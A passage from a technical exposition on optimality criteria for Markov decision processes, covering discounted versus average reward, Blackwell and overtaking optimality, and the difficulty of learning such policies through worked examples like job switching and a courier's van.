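Ross obtains such a solution from discounted values. Let V(i) be the best discounted sum from state i with discount factor γ, and let s be a fixed state. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ)V(s) tends to g and V(i) − V(s) tends to h(i), at least along a suitable sequence of discount factors. This works if one constant bounds the differences V(i) − V(j) for all pairs of states and all discount factors in the sequence.

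The wage process with a return to training violates this condition. At γ = 0.99, V is 82.2 at level 1 and approaches 100 as the level rises, a difference of 17.8. At γ = 0.9999 the difference is about 198, and it grows roughly like 2/√(1−γ). The best average is 1 from every level, yet the differences are unbounded. This could not happen with finitely many states. Sennott states in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* that in a finite process these differences remain bounded exactly when the best average is the same from every state.

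The optimality equation for the wage does have a solution. With g = 1 it reads

1 + h(i) = the larger of h(i+1) and 1 − 1/i + h(i).

Working always falls short of the left side by 1/i, so h(i+1) must equal h(i) + 1. The solution is h(i) = i, which is unbounded. The maximising action at every level is to train, and a policy that always trains earns nothing. Under the maximising actions, the total reward over n steps equals n·g minus the change in h. Derman's theorem assumes that h is bounded, so the change in h contributes nothing to the long-run average. Here h rises by 1 at every step of training, which cancels the whole gain.

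The discount-optimal policies in this example are good. At γ = 0.99 the agent can settle at level 10 and average 0.9, and at γ = 0.9999 it can settle at level 100 and average 0.99. Only the limit of these policies, training forever, is bad. Ross gives a process in which the discount-optimal policies are bad too. Suppose a tenant pays 1 a month and can switch, in month n, to a contract with n free months followed by a rent of 2 forever. The long-run average cost is 1 a month if the tenant never switches and 2 if they switch at any date. But switching lowers the discounted cost as soon as γ^n is below 1/2. At γ = 0.99 the best time to switch is around month 138, which cuts the discounted cost from 100 to about 87.5. However close γ is to 1, the discount-optimal tenant eventually switches and so averages 2 a month.

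### Conditions that bring the process back

Recurrence conditions ensure that the agent keeps returning to states it has visited before. Derman and Arthur Veinott required that every deterministic stationary policy return the process to some fixed state, and that a single bound on the mean return time hold for all policies and starting states. The ladder shows why the bound must be uniform. Every deterministic stationary policy on the ladder returns to the ground in finite mean time, but an agent settled at rung i takes 2^i steps on average, so no single bound covers every policy. In the wage process, the agent never returns to a lower level.

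Ross considers a strong form of recurrence, in which every step has probability α of sending the agent to a fixed state, whatever the agent does. The average reward of a stationary policy then equals α times a discounted sum with discount factor 1 − α. If the agent had a 1% chance of falling back to level 1 at every step, its best policy would be to train up to level 10 or 11 and then work until the next fall, for an average of 0.01 × 82.2, or about 0.82. The risk of falling would lower the best achievable average, but it would also give the agent an optimal stationary policy.

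Hordijk's conditions require that the long-run shares of time a stationary policy spends in each state add up to 1, and that each share change continuously as one policy approaches another. The wage process meets the second condition but not the first, because an agent that always trains spends a zero share of its time at each level. The ladder meets the first condition but not the second. As the rung at which the agent plans to settle rises, its policy approaches never settling and the share of time it spends on the ground tends to 1/3, but an agent that never settles spends half its time there.

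Linn Sennott's 1989 conditions, in *Average Cost Optimal Stationary Policies in Infinite State Markov Decision Processes*, allow unbounded costs. They hold if some state has the smallest discounted cost and one stationary policy reaches that state from everywhere at finite expected cost and makes the process irreducible and ergodic. The wage process has no state with the smallest discounted cost, since every level is worse than the next. Cavazos-Cadena's *Solution to the Optimality Equation in a Class of Markov Decision Chains* assumes that, for any given number, the cost exceeds that number outside a finite set of states. The wage process violates this assumption, because further training makes later work more profitable.

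Recent papers on infinite state spaces still have to rule out such drift. *Partially Observable Restless Bandits for Age-Optimal Scheduling over Markov Channels* (2026) notes that its scheduling problem might have no optimal deterministic stationary policy, then proves that one exists by verifying sufficient conditions. Because the average-cost optimality equation may still be unavailable, the paper works out the form of the discount-optimal policies and shows that the average-cost policy has the same form.

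Researchers in reinforcement learning tend to assume such conditions. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) allows infinitely many states but assumes that a deterministic stationary policy attains the same optimal average from every state. The wage process also has the same optimal average from every state, but no deterministic stationary policy attains it. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (2024) assumes a Lyapunov function, a non-negative function of the state that tends to fall whenever the process is far out, at a rate that holds for every policy. The wage process has no such function, because an agent that always trains never returns to an earlier state.

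## A better job that can be taken up at any time

In the wage example, there was no best date to start work because one more step of training always led to higher total earnings in the end. Suppose instead that there is only one better job and its pay never changes. Waiting then brings no benefit, yet a policy that delays taking the job for any finite time is still optimal under the average criterion.

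The agent starts in a job that pays 1 per step. At any step it can stay, or it can give up that step's pay and move permanently to a job that pays 2 at every later step. Flesch and colleagues use this process, which has two states and no randomness, to compare criteria. The only deterministic stationary policies are moving at once and never moving, because an agent that waits exactly n steps before moving has to count them.

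### The price of waiting

Moving costs the agent 1 now and earns it an extra 1 at every later step. With discount factor γ, the move is worth −1 + γ/(1−γ), or (2γ−1)/(1−γ), at the step when it happens. An agent that stays for n steps and then moves has the discounted sum

[1 + γ^n(2γ − 1)]/(1 − γ).

If γ is below 1/2, the agent should stay forever, because moving at any time lowers its discounted total. If γ is above 1/2, the agent should move at once, because each step of waiting multiplies the gain from moving by γ. If γ is exactly 1/2, every policy is worth 2. Flesch and colleagues break this tie by comparing the discounted totals at finite horizons. After ten steps, staying forever is ahead of moving at once by 1/512, and this lead shrinks as the horizon grows but never reaches zero.

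The average criterion gives a very different ranking.

| Steps before moving | Average reward | Bias | Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 198 | 19,998 |
| 10 | 2 | −12 | 188.6 | 19,988 |
| 100 | 2 | −102 | 135.9 | 19,898.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | −1,000,002 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Never moves | 1 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.9999, waiting a million steps before moving to the better job has almost exactly the same discounted value as never moving, because γ^1,000,000 is about 4 × 10^−44. Under the average-reward criterion, the same delay is as good as moving at once, and only never moving is worse.

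The agent can also delay the move at random. If it moves with probability p at each step, its average reward is 2 for every p above 0 and 1 at p = 0. At p = 0.001 it waits 999 steps on average, yet the average-reward criterion rates this policy as highly as moving at once. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that the average reward can jump in this way when the policy changes slightly, which can make gradient-based methods inefficient. Here the gradient is zero at every positive p, so following it does not lead a learner to move sooner.

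### Gain, bias and the terms after them

The discounted sum can separate the delays if one looks at its parts. For an agent that moves after n steps it equals

2/(1−γ) − 2 − n + a term that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

At γ = 0.99 and n = 10, the first three parts come to 188 and the vanishing term adds the remaining 0.63. The gain is 2 and the bias is −2 − n, because the agent earns 1 less than someone who earns 2 at every step during each of the n waiting steps, and 2 less on the step of the move. Once the agent has moved, its total reward after T steps is exactly 2T − 2 − n, so moving at once is also best under the overtaking criterion.

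Policies have to be compared on gain before bias. Never moving has the highest bias in the table, 0, but its gain of 1 creates a shortfall of 1/(1−γ) against the others, which exceeds any fixed difference in bias once γ is close enough to 1.

In 1969 Arthur Veinott extended this idea to a whole family of criteria. As Dewanto and Gallagher describe it, a policy is k-discount optimal, for k = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, if against every rival

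lim, as γ → 1, of (1−γ)^(−k) · [its discounted sum − the rival's] ≥ 0.

With k = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. With k = 0, it becomes the 1-optimality of the first section, which compares the bias of policies that have the best gain. Higher values of k magnify smaller and smaller differences, so each criterion is at least as selective as the one before.

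In some processes, comparing policies requires the higher terms. Dewanto and Gallagher reproduce a three-state example in which two policies both collect a total of 2 before the rewards stop. Suppose that one collects 2 at once and the other collects 1 at each of two steps. Both have gain 0 and bias 2, so gain, bias and undiscounted total reward all fail to separate them. Their discounted sums are 2 and 1 + γ. The difference, 1 − γ, goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, but with k = 1 the formula divides it by 1 − γ, which gives a lead of 1 to the policy that collects everything at once.

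*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines these terms recursively. A policy's next term is the bias it would have if the reward in each state were the negative of the previous term. In the three-state example, the policy that collects 2 at once passes through one state of bias 2, so its next term is −2. The other policy passes through a state of bias 2 and then one of bias 1, so its next term is −3. A policy that is best at every order is Blackwell-optimal. Veinott showed that the comparison can stop at order |S|, the number of states.

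Dewanto and Gallagher state that the gain alone is enough when every policy keeps returning to every state. A variant of the courier's van shows that this is too strong. Suppose the courier can drive hard, which earns 3 a day and breaks the van with probability 1/2, or drive harder, which earns 3.5 and breaks it with probability 3/4. Under either policy the van keeps returning to both states, working and broken, and the average is 2 a day. But starting from a working van, the bias is 2/3 for driving hard and 6/7 for driving harder, so only driving harder is Blackwell-optimal.

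### Why a finite process has a Blackwell-optimal policy

Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof of Blackwell's 1962 theorem that every finite process has a Blackwell-optimal stationary policy. The proof follows Martin Puterman's textbook.

Under a deterministic stationary policy, the discounted value of each state equals its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, gives each value as a ratio of two determinants, which are polynomials in γ. In the job process, the ratios are 2γ/(1−γ) for moving at once and 1/(1−γ) for never moving.

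The difference between two such ratios is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points, and it keeps its sign between them. The ranking of two policies from any given state therefore changes only finitely often. In the job process it changes once, at γ = 1/2.

A finite process has finitely many states and finitely many deterministic stationary policies. There is a largest value of γ at which two of these policies change order in some state, and it is below 1. A policy that is optimal at a γ above this value stays optimal as γ approaches 1, because no other policy becomes better than it. Policies that count steps or randomise do no better, since at every γ some deterministic stationary policy is at least as good as all of them.

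The argument fails when there are infinitely many policies. With the growing prize, the discount factors at which the best date changes get arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no largest one.

Even in a finite process, the best action can change many times as the discount factor γ varies. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct a process in which one action gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, while the other leads through a chain of states. The discounted sum of the rewards along the chain is a polynomial in γ, and they can set the rewards so that it crosses 1 at any points they choose. With six states, the best action can change at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the action that is best at 0.5 is worse at 0.7 and best again at 0.9.

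The theorem also has counterparts for other models. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends Blackwell optimality to agents that consider risk as well as expected reward.

### Computing such a policy

Policy iteration is an algorithm that evaluates a policy, improves it and repeats. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, describes a version that improves the gain first and the bias afterwards. Two sets of equations give the evaluation:

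- The gain of a state equals the expected gain of the next state.
- The gain plus the bias of a state equals the reward plus the expected bias of the next state.

Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of never moving, which has a gain of 1 in the old job and 2 in the new one. Moving leads to a state with a higher gain, so the algorithm immediately switches to moving. The gain is then 2 in both states. The bias is 0 in the new job, and in the old job it solves 2 + bias = 0 + 0, which gives −2. Replacing moving with staying for one step would make the right-hand side of this equation 1 − 2 = −1, while the left-hand side is 2 − 2 = 0. Staying is therefore worse by 1, and the algorithm stops.

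If several actions tie on gain and bias, the algorithm must go on to the next term. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method by Michael O'Sullivan and Veinott that solves |S| + 1 such stages in turn, each with three linear programs. It runs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation in 2023.

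Another approach calculates with functions of γ instead of numbers. In *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, Hordijk et al. (1985) run the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, on rational functions (ratios of polynomials). One function can be counted as larger than another if its value is larger for every γ close enough to 1. By this rule 2γ/(1−γ) is larger than 1/(1−γ), so moving at once is better, and there is no need to choose a γ. The same calculations give the optimal policies over the whole range of discount factors. *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions* (Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, 2025) returns to this idea, and Boone and Tuynman credit it with new guarantees on the amount of computation.

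### How close to 1 is close enough

It would be simpler to solve an ordinary discounted problem with a high enough γ. The difficulty lies in knowing what is high enough. A natural candidate is the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, but Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this is not sufficient. In their example, the agent chooses once among three actions:

- Action A is worth 1 at every γ.
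- Action B is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- Action C is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

B beats A when the discount factor γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is optimal from 1/2 onwards. C never beats A but ties with it at γ = 3/4, so an agent that solves the problem at that discount factor may choose C, even though A is the only Blackwell-optimal action.

Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore use the Blackwell discount factor, the smallest number above which the discount-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is 3/4 in this example and 1/2 in the job process. They present the concept as new, but Flesch and colleagues defined the same quantity under the same name in 2017. They mainly add a bound that holds for every finite process with rational data.

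The bound comes from the polynomials in Blackwell's proof. If two policies tie at some γ, that γ is a root of a polynomial of degree at most 2|S| − 1, and 1 is always a root of the same polynomial. A theorem by Siegfried Rump gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients, so a tie cannot occur too close to 1. If all probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator m, and r is the largest numerator of a reward in absolute value, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

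η = 1/[2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N], N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| · r · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|.

For the job process, |S| = 2, m = 1 and r = 2, so N = 3, L = 128 and η is about 5 × 10^−9. The formula gives a discount factor of 0.999999995, although any factor above 0.5 would work. With ten states and the same rewards, η is about 10^−160, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round 1 − η to 1.

The bound is still useful in theory because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and some exact methods for linear programs need time that depends on the number of digits. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal and average-optimal policies without any assumption about how the states connect. Policy iteration could take far too long at such a γ, since its known bound grows with 1/(1−γ). Grand-Clément and Petrik suggest looking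 for tighter bounds for particular kinds of process.

Setting γ too high also causes rounding errors. At γ = 1 − 10^−9, a policy with an average reward of 2 has a discounted value of about two billion. At that size, a computer that keeps 16 significant digits cannot represent differences much smaller than a millionth, and the terms after the bias are only about a billionth. Dewanto and Gallagher conclude that γ must be high enough for Blackwell optimality but not so high that rounding erases the terms needed to compare policies.

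*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) defines this threshold for games with two opposing players. Each vector of rewards has its own threshold, above which a pair of Blackwell-optimal strategies is optimal for both players.

### Why learning one is hard

A reinforcement learner has to estimate the process instead of knowing it in advance, and a tiny error can halve its long-run average income. At γ = 0.501, the discounted value of moving at once is only 0.004 higher than that of staying forever, so an algorithm guaranteed to return a policy within 0.01 of the optimum may return either one. If it returns the policy of staying, the agent earns an average of 1 instead of 2. At γ = 0.5001, the difference in discounted value is about a tenth as large.

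Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any error above zero, there is a process in which a policy within that error of the optimum is not even gain-optimal. These processes offer a small reward nearby and a large one far away. If the agent can earn 0.01 per step where it is, or travel for H steps to a place that pays 1 per step, travelling is better only when γ^H exceeds 0.01. The threshold for γ is about 0.63 for H = 10, 0.955 for H = 100 and 0.995 for H = 1,000. An agent that knows both rewards and the distance can compute the threshold. If it knows only two of the three, for any γ it picks there is a process, consistent with what it knows, in which the discount-optimal policy takes the small reward.

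Denis tested a process of this kind with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that guarantees, with a chosen probability, a policy within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. With γ less than 10^−10 above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs ended with a policy that takes the small reward, after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the Blackwell-optimal policy, after about 100 billion steps. The best policy beat the next best by only about 0.0005 in the first setting and 0.0025 in the second, far less than the tolerance, so the successful runs did better than the guarantee required. Because there were only ten runs on one small process, the results can only illustrate the theorem.

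Boone and Tuynman show that choosing a better γ does not remove the difficulty. In a version of their example with jobs, the new job pays 1 + θ, and the agent must estimate θ from noisy samples. Moving is better if θ is positive, however small, but staying is better if θ is 0, because the jobs then pay the same and moving loses a step's pay. When θ is 0, the agent's estimate is above 0 about half the time, no matter how many samples it has. If the agent always picks the best policy for its current estimate, it will therefore pick the wrong one about half the time.

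Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, HOPE, treats policies as tied when the estimated difference between them is below a tolerance, and then compares them on the next term. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4). The sampling error shrinks faster, roughly like t^(−1/2), so if θ is 0, after some point the agent keeps treating the jobs as tied and stays. If θ is 0.1, the tolerance falls below 0.1 after 10,000 steps, and from about then on the agent chooses by gain. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for gain, bias and every higher order.

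The agent may still never know that its recommendation is right. In the job example, no finite sample can show that θ is exactly 0 rather than a tiny positive number. Boone and Tuynman prove, for finite processes in which the agent can get from any state to any other, that an algorithm can stop with a guarantee only if the process has a single Bellman-optimal policy, meaning a policy whose gain and bias satisfy the optimality equations in every state. The condition is the same whether the agent is looking for a gain-optimal, a bias-optimal or a Blackwell-optimal policy. A process can have a unique bias-optimal policy and still fail this condition. At θ = 0, staying is the only bias-optimal policy, but moving also satisfies the optimality equations.

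There is less theory for learners whose rewards count during learning. Boone and Gaujal (2023) note in *Identification of Blackwell Optimal Policies for Deterministic MDPs* that nobody had yet formulated the problem of minimising regret, the reward lost during learning, for Blackwell optimality.

### Average or discounted reward for learners

Most reinforcement learning uses discounted reward. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is a mistake in continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, which don't break up into episodes.

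Their main argument concerns agents that cannot represent every policy. Discounted optimality requires a policy to be best from every state. Such a policy exists in any finite process, but in a large problem the agent has to use a compact approximation, which may be unable to represent it. The remaining policies may then be impossible to rank. Suppose an agent cannot tell two rooms apart and has to act the same way in both. Going left gives a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B, and going right gives 0 in A and 1 in B. Whatever the agent does, the next room is A with probability 0.7. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 1.7 from A and 0.7 from B, while going right is worth 0.3 from A and 1.3 from B, so neither policy is better from both rooms. The average reward is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, so left ranks higher by that criterion.

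One could also rank policies by a weighted average of their discounted values over the states. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on the starting state because a long-lived agent may never return there. If each state's weight is the share of time the agent spends in it, the discount factor doesn't affect the ranking. In the example, left scores 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.4, which is its average reward divided by 1 − γ. The score has this form at every γ because an agent whose state follows its long-run distribution expects the average reward at every later step.

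Common algorithms do not maximise average reward for every γ. Q-learning estimates the discounted value of each action and picks the highest in each state, which is not the same as maximising the weighted average. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes lead back to the start in five steps, the larger reward gives an average of 0.4 per step rather than 0.2, but Q-learning takes the smaller one unless γ is above about 0.84.

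Raising γ solves these problems in principle. In the two-room example, left becomes the better action in both rooms once γ exceeds about 0.71. Naik and colleagues object that the threshold is unknown in practice and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They recommend methods that maximise average reward directly. These methods subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward, so the values they learn stay finite without discounting. Schwartz proposed the first such learning algorithm in 1993, and RVI Q-learning, published in 2001, has convergence guarantees.

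These methods can do better than their objective requires. In the job process, the optimality equation with g = 2 gives a relative value of −2 to the old job and 0 to the new one. In the old job, moving scores 0 − 2 + 0 = −2 and staying scores 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. A learner that has solved the equation in both states therefore moves at once, even though a delay of a million steps would also be optimal under the average criterion. Solving the equation does not always lead to the policy with the best bias, though. In the original courier example, gentle and hard driving tie in the equation, but only hard driving has the best bias.

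Dewanto and Gallagher also favour methods without discounting, but they treat the average as a first step towards Veinott's finer criteria. They credit discounting with the convergence and lower variance mentioned in the first section, and with a theory that does not depend on how the states connect. Average reward, by contrast, may differ between regions that the agent cannot leave. If the average depends on the starting state, average reward can also leave policies unranked, which weakens the argument of Naik and colleagues. Tasks that end are another problem for average reward, because every policy averages 0 if the rewards stop, as with the one-off prize.

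Language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question are a recent case of this kind. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten the reasoning without losing accuracy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each written token (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. One policy is right 90% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens, another is equally accurate with 400, and a third is right 80% of the time with 100. At γ = 0.999, their discounted rewards are about 0.33, 0.60 and 0.72, so the least accurate policy scores highest. At γ = 0.9999, they are about 0.81, 0.86 and 0.79, so the accurate 400-token policy scores highest. A Blackwell-optimal policy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. The paper proves that such policies exist even when the agent is restricted to a finite class of policies. Here a discount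 factor close to 1 serves the designer's purpose and is not just a convenience. This does not refute Naik and colleagues, whose argument is about tasks that never end.

For continuing tasks, researchers have also used discounting to find policies with a nearly optimal average. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 2021 result by Yujia Jin and Aaron Sidford that, for a suitable γ, a policy whose discounted sum is within ε/(3(1−γ)) of the best has an average reward within ε of the best. If γ = 0.99 is suitable and ε = 0.1, the permitted discounted error is about 3.3. In the job process, staying forever falls short of the best discounted sum by 98, so the learner cannot mistake it for a good policy. Jin and Sidford avoid the trouble Denis describes because their γ is well above the threshold, but the right γ depends on a property of the process that the learner may not know.

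Average-reward methods need similar knowledge, although Naik and colleagues claim that they automatically plan over the appropriate horizon. Boone and Tuynman point out that sample-size bounds published in 2025 for finding a nearly gain-optimal policy still depend on the bias of the optimal policy, which a learner cannot estimate reliably in general. If the better job is a hundred unpaid steps away instead of one, the bias of moving at once is −200 instead of −2.

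## Two income streams that keep trading the lead

In the job example, an agent that moves at once ends up ahead of one that waits n steps by exactly n, and the lead stays there. Other leads never settle. Jonsson gives a three-state process, a variation on an example by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller, in which the agent makes a single choice at the start. The first action pays 2 and leads to a state that pays 0. The second pays c, a number fixed in advance, and leads to a state that pays 2. From then on the process alternates between those two states whatever the agent does. The reward streams are

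- first action: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
- second action: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

Both actions average 1 per step. If c is 0.5, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4 for the first action and 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 for the second, so the first is ahead by 1.5 after odd steps and behind by 0.5 after even steps. In general, its lead is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number.

### Which values of c the running totals can settle

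Catching up and overtaking both look at the lowest level to which the lead keeps returning.

| c | First action's lead, odd steps | First action's lead, even steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | The first overtakes the second. |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | The first catches up with the second, but not the reverse. |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Neither catches up. |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Neither catches up. |
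| 2 | 0 | −2 | The second catches up with the first, but not the reverse. |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | The second overtakes the first. |

For every c strictly between 0 and 2, each action falls behind the other by the same amount every other step, forever. No policy is overtaking optimal in Jonsson's sense, because such a policy must permanently catch up with every other policy. Choosing between the actions by coin toss does not help, because the expected total of the mixture also keeps falling behind each stream.

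An agent that knew the horizon would take the first action if the number of steps were odd and the second if it were even. Under the average criterion, the two actions would tie even if c were a million.

### Averaging the lead

Arthur Veinott's 1966 remedy was to average the lead over time. With c = 0.5, the first action's average lead is 1.5 after one step, 0.5 after two, 0.83 after three, 0.5 after four and 0.7 after five, and it converges to 0.5. For any c, the limit is 1 − c. Under average overtaking, the first action is therefore better if c is below 1, the second is better if c is above 1, and the two tie at c = 1.

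The mean lead over the first T steps is also the expected lead if the process stops at a random step, with each of the T steps equally likely. An agent in that position has no reason to favour odd horizons over even ones. The second stream can also be seen as the first one postponed by a step, with a payment of c in the meantime. Postponing a stream that averages 1 costs 1, so the agent should accept the delay only for a payment of at least 1. Jonsson bases one of his axioms for average overtaking on this idea of compensation, which a later section discusses.

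Discounting gives nearly the same answer. The first stream is worth 2/(1−γ²) and the second is worth c plus γ times that, so the difference is 2/(1+γ) − c, which tends to 1 − c as γ approaches 1. With c = 1.02, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the first action, and an agent with γ above about 0.961 takes the second. At c = 1 the first action is slightly better at every γ, so it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. Its margin vanishes as γ approaches 1, and the two actions tie under 1-optimality and average overtaking.

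Veinott conjectured that every finite process has a stationary policy that is optimal under his criterion. Denardo and Miller (1968) proved this in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting* and gave a necessary and sufficient condition for optimality. The averaging works because, as Jonsson explains, a stationary policy's reward stream in a finite process is the sum of a part that repeats forever and a part that dies out fast enough to have a finite total. If two such streams have the same average, the lead of one over the other settles into a repeating pattern, as in the three-state process, and such a pattern always has a mean.

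Flynn credits Denardo, Miller and Steven Lippman with proving that average overtaking and 1-optimality agree in finite processes. A 1-optimal policy in such a process maximizes gain first and then bias, so an agent can compute it as in the previous section, without averaging any running totals.

With infinitely many states, every average-overtaking-optimal policy is still 1-optimal, but a 1-optimal policy need not be average-overtaking-optimal. The earlier stream of 1s and 0s in blocks that double in length provides a counterexample. Its ordinary average swings between 1/3 and roughly 2/3, while its discounted average stays close to 1/2. Suppose a risky plan's lead over doing nothing equals this stream minus 0.4 at every step. This lead comes from bounded rewards, with a payment of 0.6 at the start and then a loss or gain of 1 whenever a new block begins. The difference between the two plans'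 discounted sums is the discounted average of the lead, about 0.1, so the risky plan is 1-optimal. The ordinary average of the lead keeps swinging between about −0.07 and 0.27, so under average overtaking neither plan is at least as good as the other.

Average overtaking can rank two policies as equal when catching up ranks one strictly higher, even though average overtaking ranks more pairs. Suppose an agent can borrow 1 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and must repay it the next day. Its lead over an agent that never borrows is 1 on those days and 0 on all others. Catching up ranks the borrower strictly higher because it is never behind and is ahead by 1 infinitely often. Average overtaking ranks the two as equal because the loans become increasingly rare, so the mean lead tends to 0.

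### Ramsey's saving problem

Economists came to these criteria by asking how much a society should save for later generations. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 article *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, thought it wrong to give later enjoyment less weight merely because it comes later. Without a discount factor, enjoyment over endless time has no finite sum. Ramsey assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and added up how far a plan falls short of it over time. If the gap halves every generation, a plan that starts 8 below Bliss has a total shortfall of 16, and one that starts 10 below has a total shortfall of 20. A plan that stays a fixed distance below Bliss has an infinite shortfall.

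The overtaking criterion of Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and others compares running totals directly, so it needs no finite sum of shortfalls. Jonsson notes that concerns about fairness and sustainability traditionally ruled out both discounting and average reward when the rewards stand for the consumption of future generations. The three-state process shows the problem with the average, because if each step is a generation, the average gives no weight to c, which is everything the first generation receives.

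Gale's 1967 paper on economic development, which Jonsson cites for further examples, contains cases where no overtaking-optimal plan exists. In 1970 William Brock studied "weakly maximal" programmes, which are plans that no other plan overtakes. Both actions in the three-state process are weakly maximal for every c between 0 and 2, so a society could choose a first payment of 0.01 over 2, or choose 2 and a different order of rich and poor generations over 1.99. Brock's criterion permits these choices and their opposites, whereas average overtaking gives a definite answer.

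### Swings without a cycle

The lead keeps swinging between the two streams because the process alternates between its states with perfect regularity. A small irregularity would make the swings die out. Suppose that after the first step the process always has a 1% chance of staying where it is instead of switching. The swings in the expected lead then shrink by 2% per step, and the lead settles at about 0.99 − c. With c = 0.9, the first action is ahead for good after about 120 steps.

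Overtaking can also fail in aperiodic processes, whose state probabilities do not cycle. According to *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999), Barry Brown constructed an aperiodic process that has no overtaking policy, stationary or not, although it does have a best policy among the stationary ones.

The courier's van behaves the same way if the courier chooses, as in the previous section, between driving hard (3 a day, with a breakdown half the time) and driving harder (3.5 a day, with a breakdown three times in four). Counting repairs, both average 2 a day. A hard day earns 1 more than that average and a harder day 1.5 more, which in each case is twice the chance of a breakdown. Each repair then loses 2 relative to the average. The courier's expected total therefore exceeds a steady 2 a day by exactly twice the probability that the van is now awaiting repair.

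The table gives this excess at the end of each day, for a van that starts out working.

| Policy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always harder | 1.50 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Harder on odd days, hard on even days | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.34 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 1.20 (odd), 0.40 (even) |
| Hard on odd days, harder on even days | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.40 (odd), 1.20 (even) |

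Under any stationary policy the swings die out, and always driving harder overtakes every other stationary policy. A courier who alternates keeps the swings going. In the long run, on odd days the second policy in the table is about 0.34 ahead of always driving harder, and on even days it is about 0.46 behind, so neither policy stays ahead.

No policy can catch up with both alternating policies, so no overtaking-optimal policy exists. To do so, a policy would need an excess close to 1.2 every day, which means the van would have to be broken with probability close to 0.6 every morning. But if the van is broken with probability 0.6 one morning, it works with probability 0.4, so the chance of finding it broken the next morning is at most 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. An average-overtaking optimal policy does exist. Always driving harder has a mean excess of 0.86, compared with 0.8 for the alternating policies,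 and no policy can reach a higher mean.

The failure depends on an exact tie between the two ways of driving. If a harder day paid 3.6, each hard day would cost the courier about 0.09 in the long run, and always driving harder would overtake every other policy. The failure in the three-state process is less delicate because it occurs for a whole range of values of c, but it requires the perfect alternation.

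Brown was interested in agents that know how many steps remain. *On the Iterative Method of Dynamic Programming on a Finite Space* (Brown, 1965) gives an example in which the only policy that is best for every number of remaining steps alternates forever between two decision rules. The same happens with the van. On the last day the courier should drive harder, because nobody has to pay for the repair. The day before, driving hard is better than driving harder (4.75 over the two days against 4.375), because a working van is worth more on the last day than on average. One day earlier, driving harder is better again (7.31 against 7.13), and the alternation continues for any number of days.

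Brown also proved that in every finite process some stationary policy has the same average as the best alternating one, and that its total never falls short by more than a fixed constant. For the van, always driving harder falls about 0.34 short at long horizons. This loss does not affect the average because it does not grow with time. Brown left open whether the best policy always becomes periodic.

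Nowak and Vega-Amaya's example has no best policy even among the stationary ones. Their process is aperiodic and geometrically ergodic, meaning the state probabilities approach their long-run values at a geometric rate. The result concerns what they call strong overtaking optimality. In a finite aperiodic process, the lead between two stationary policies with the same average always converges. If the limit is not zero, one policy overtakes the other, and if it is zero, each catches up with the other. Two such policies can therefore go unranked only under a criterion, like the strong one, that counts a shortfall against a policy even when it shrinks to zero.

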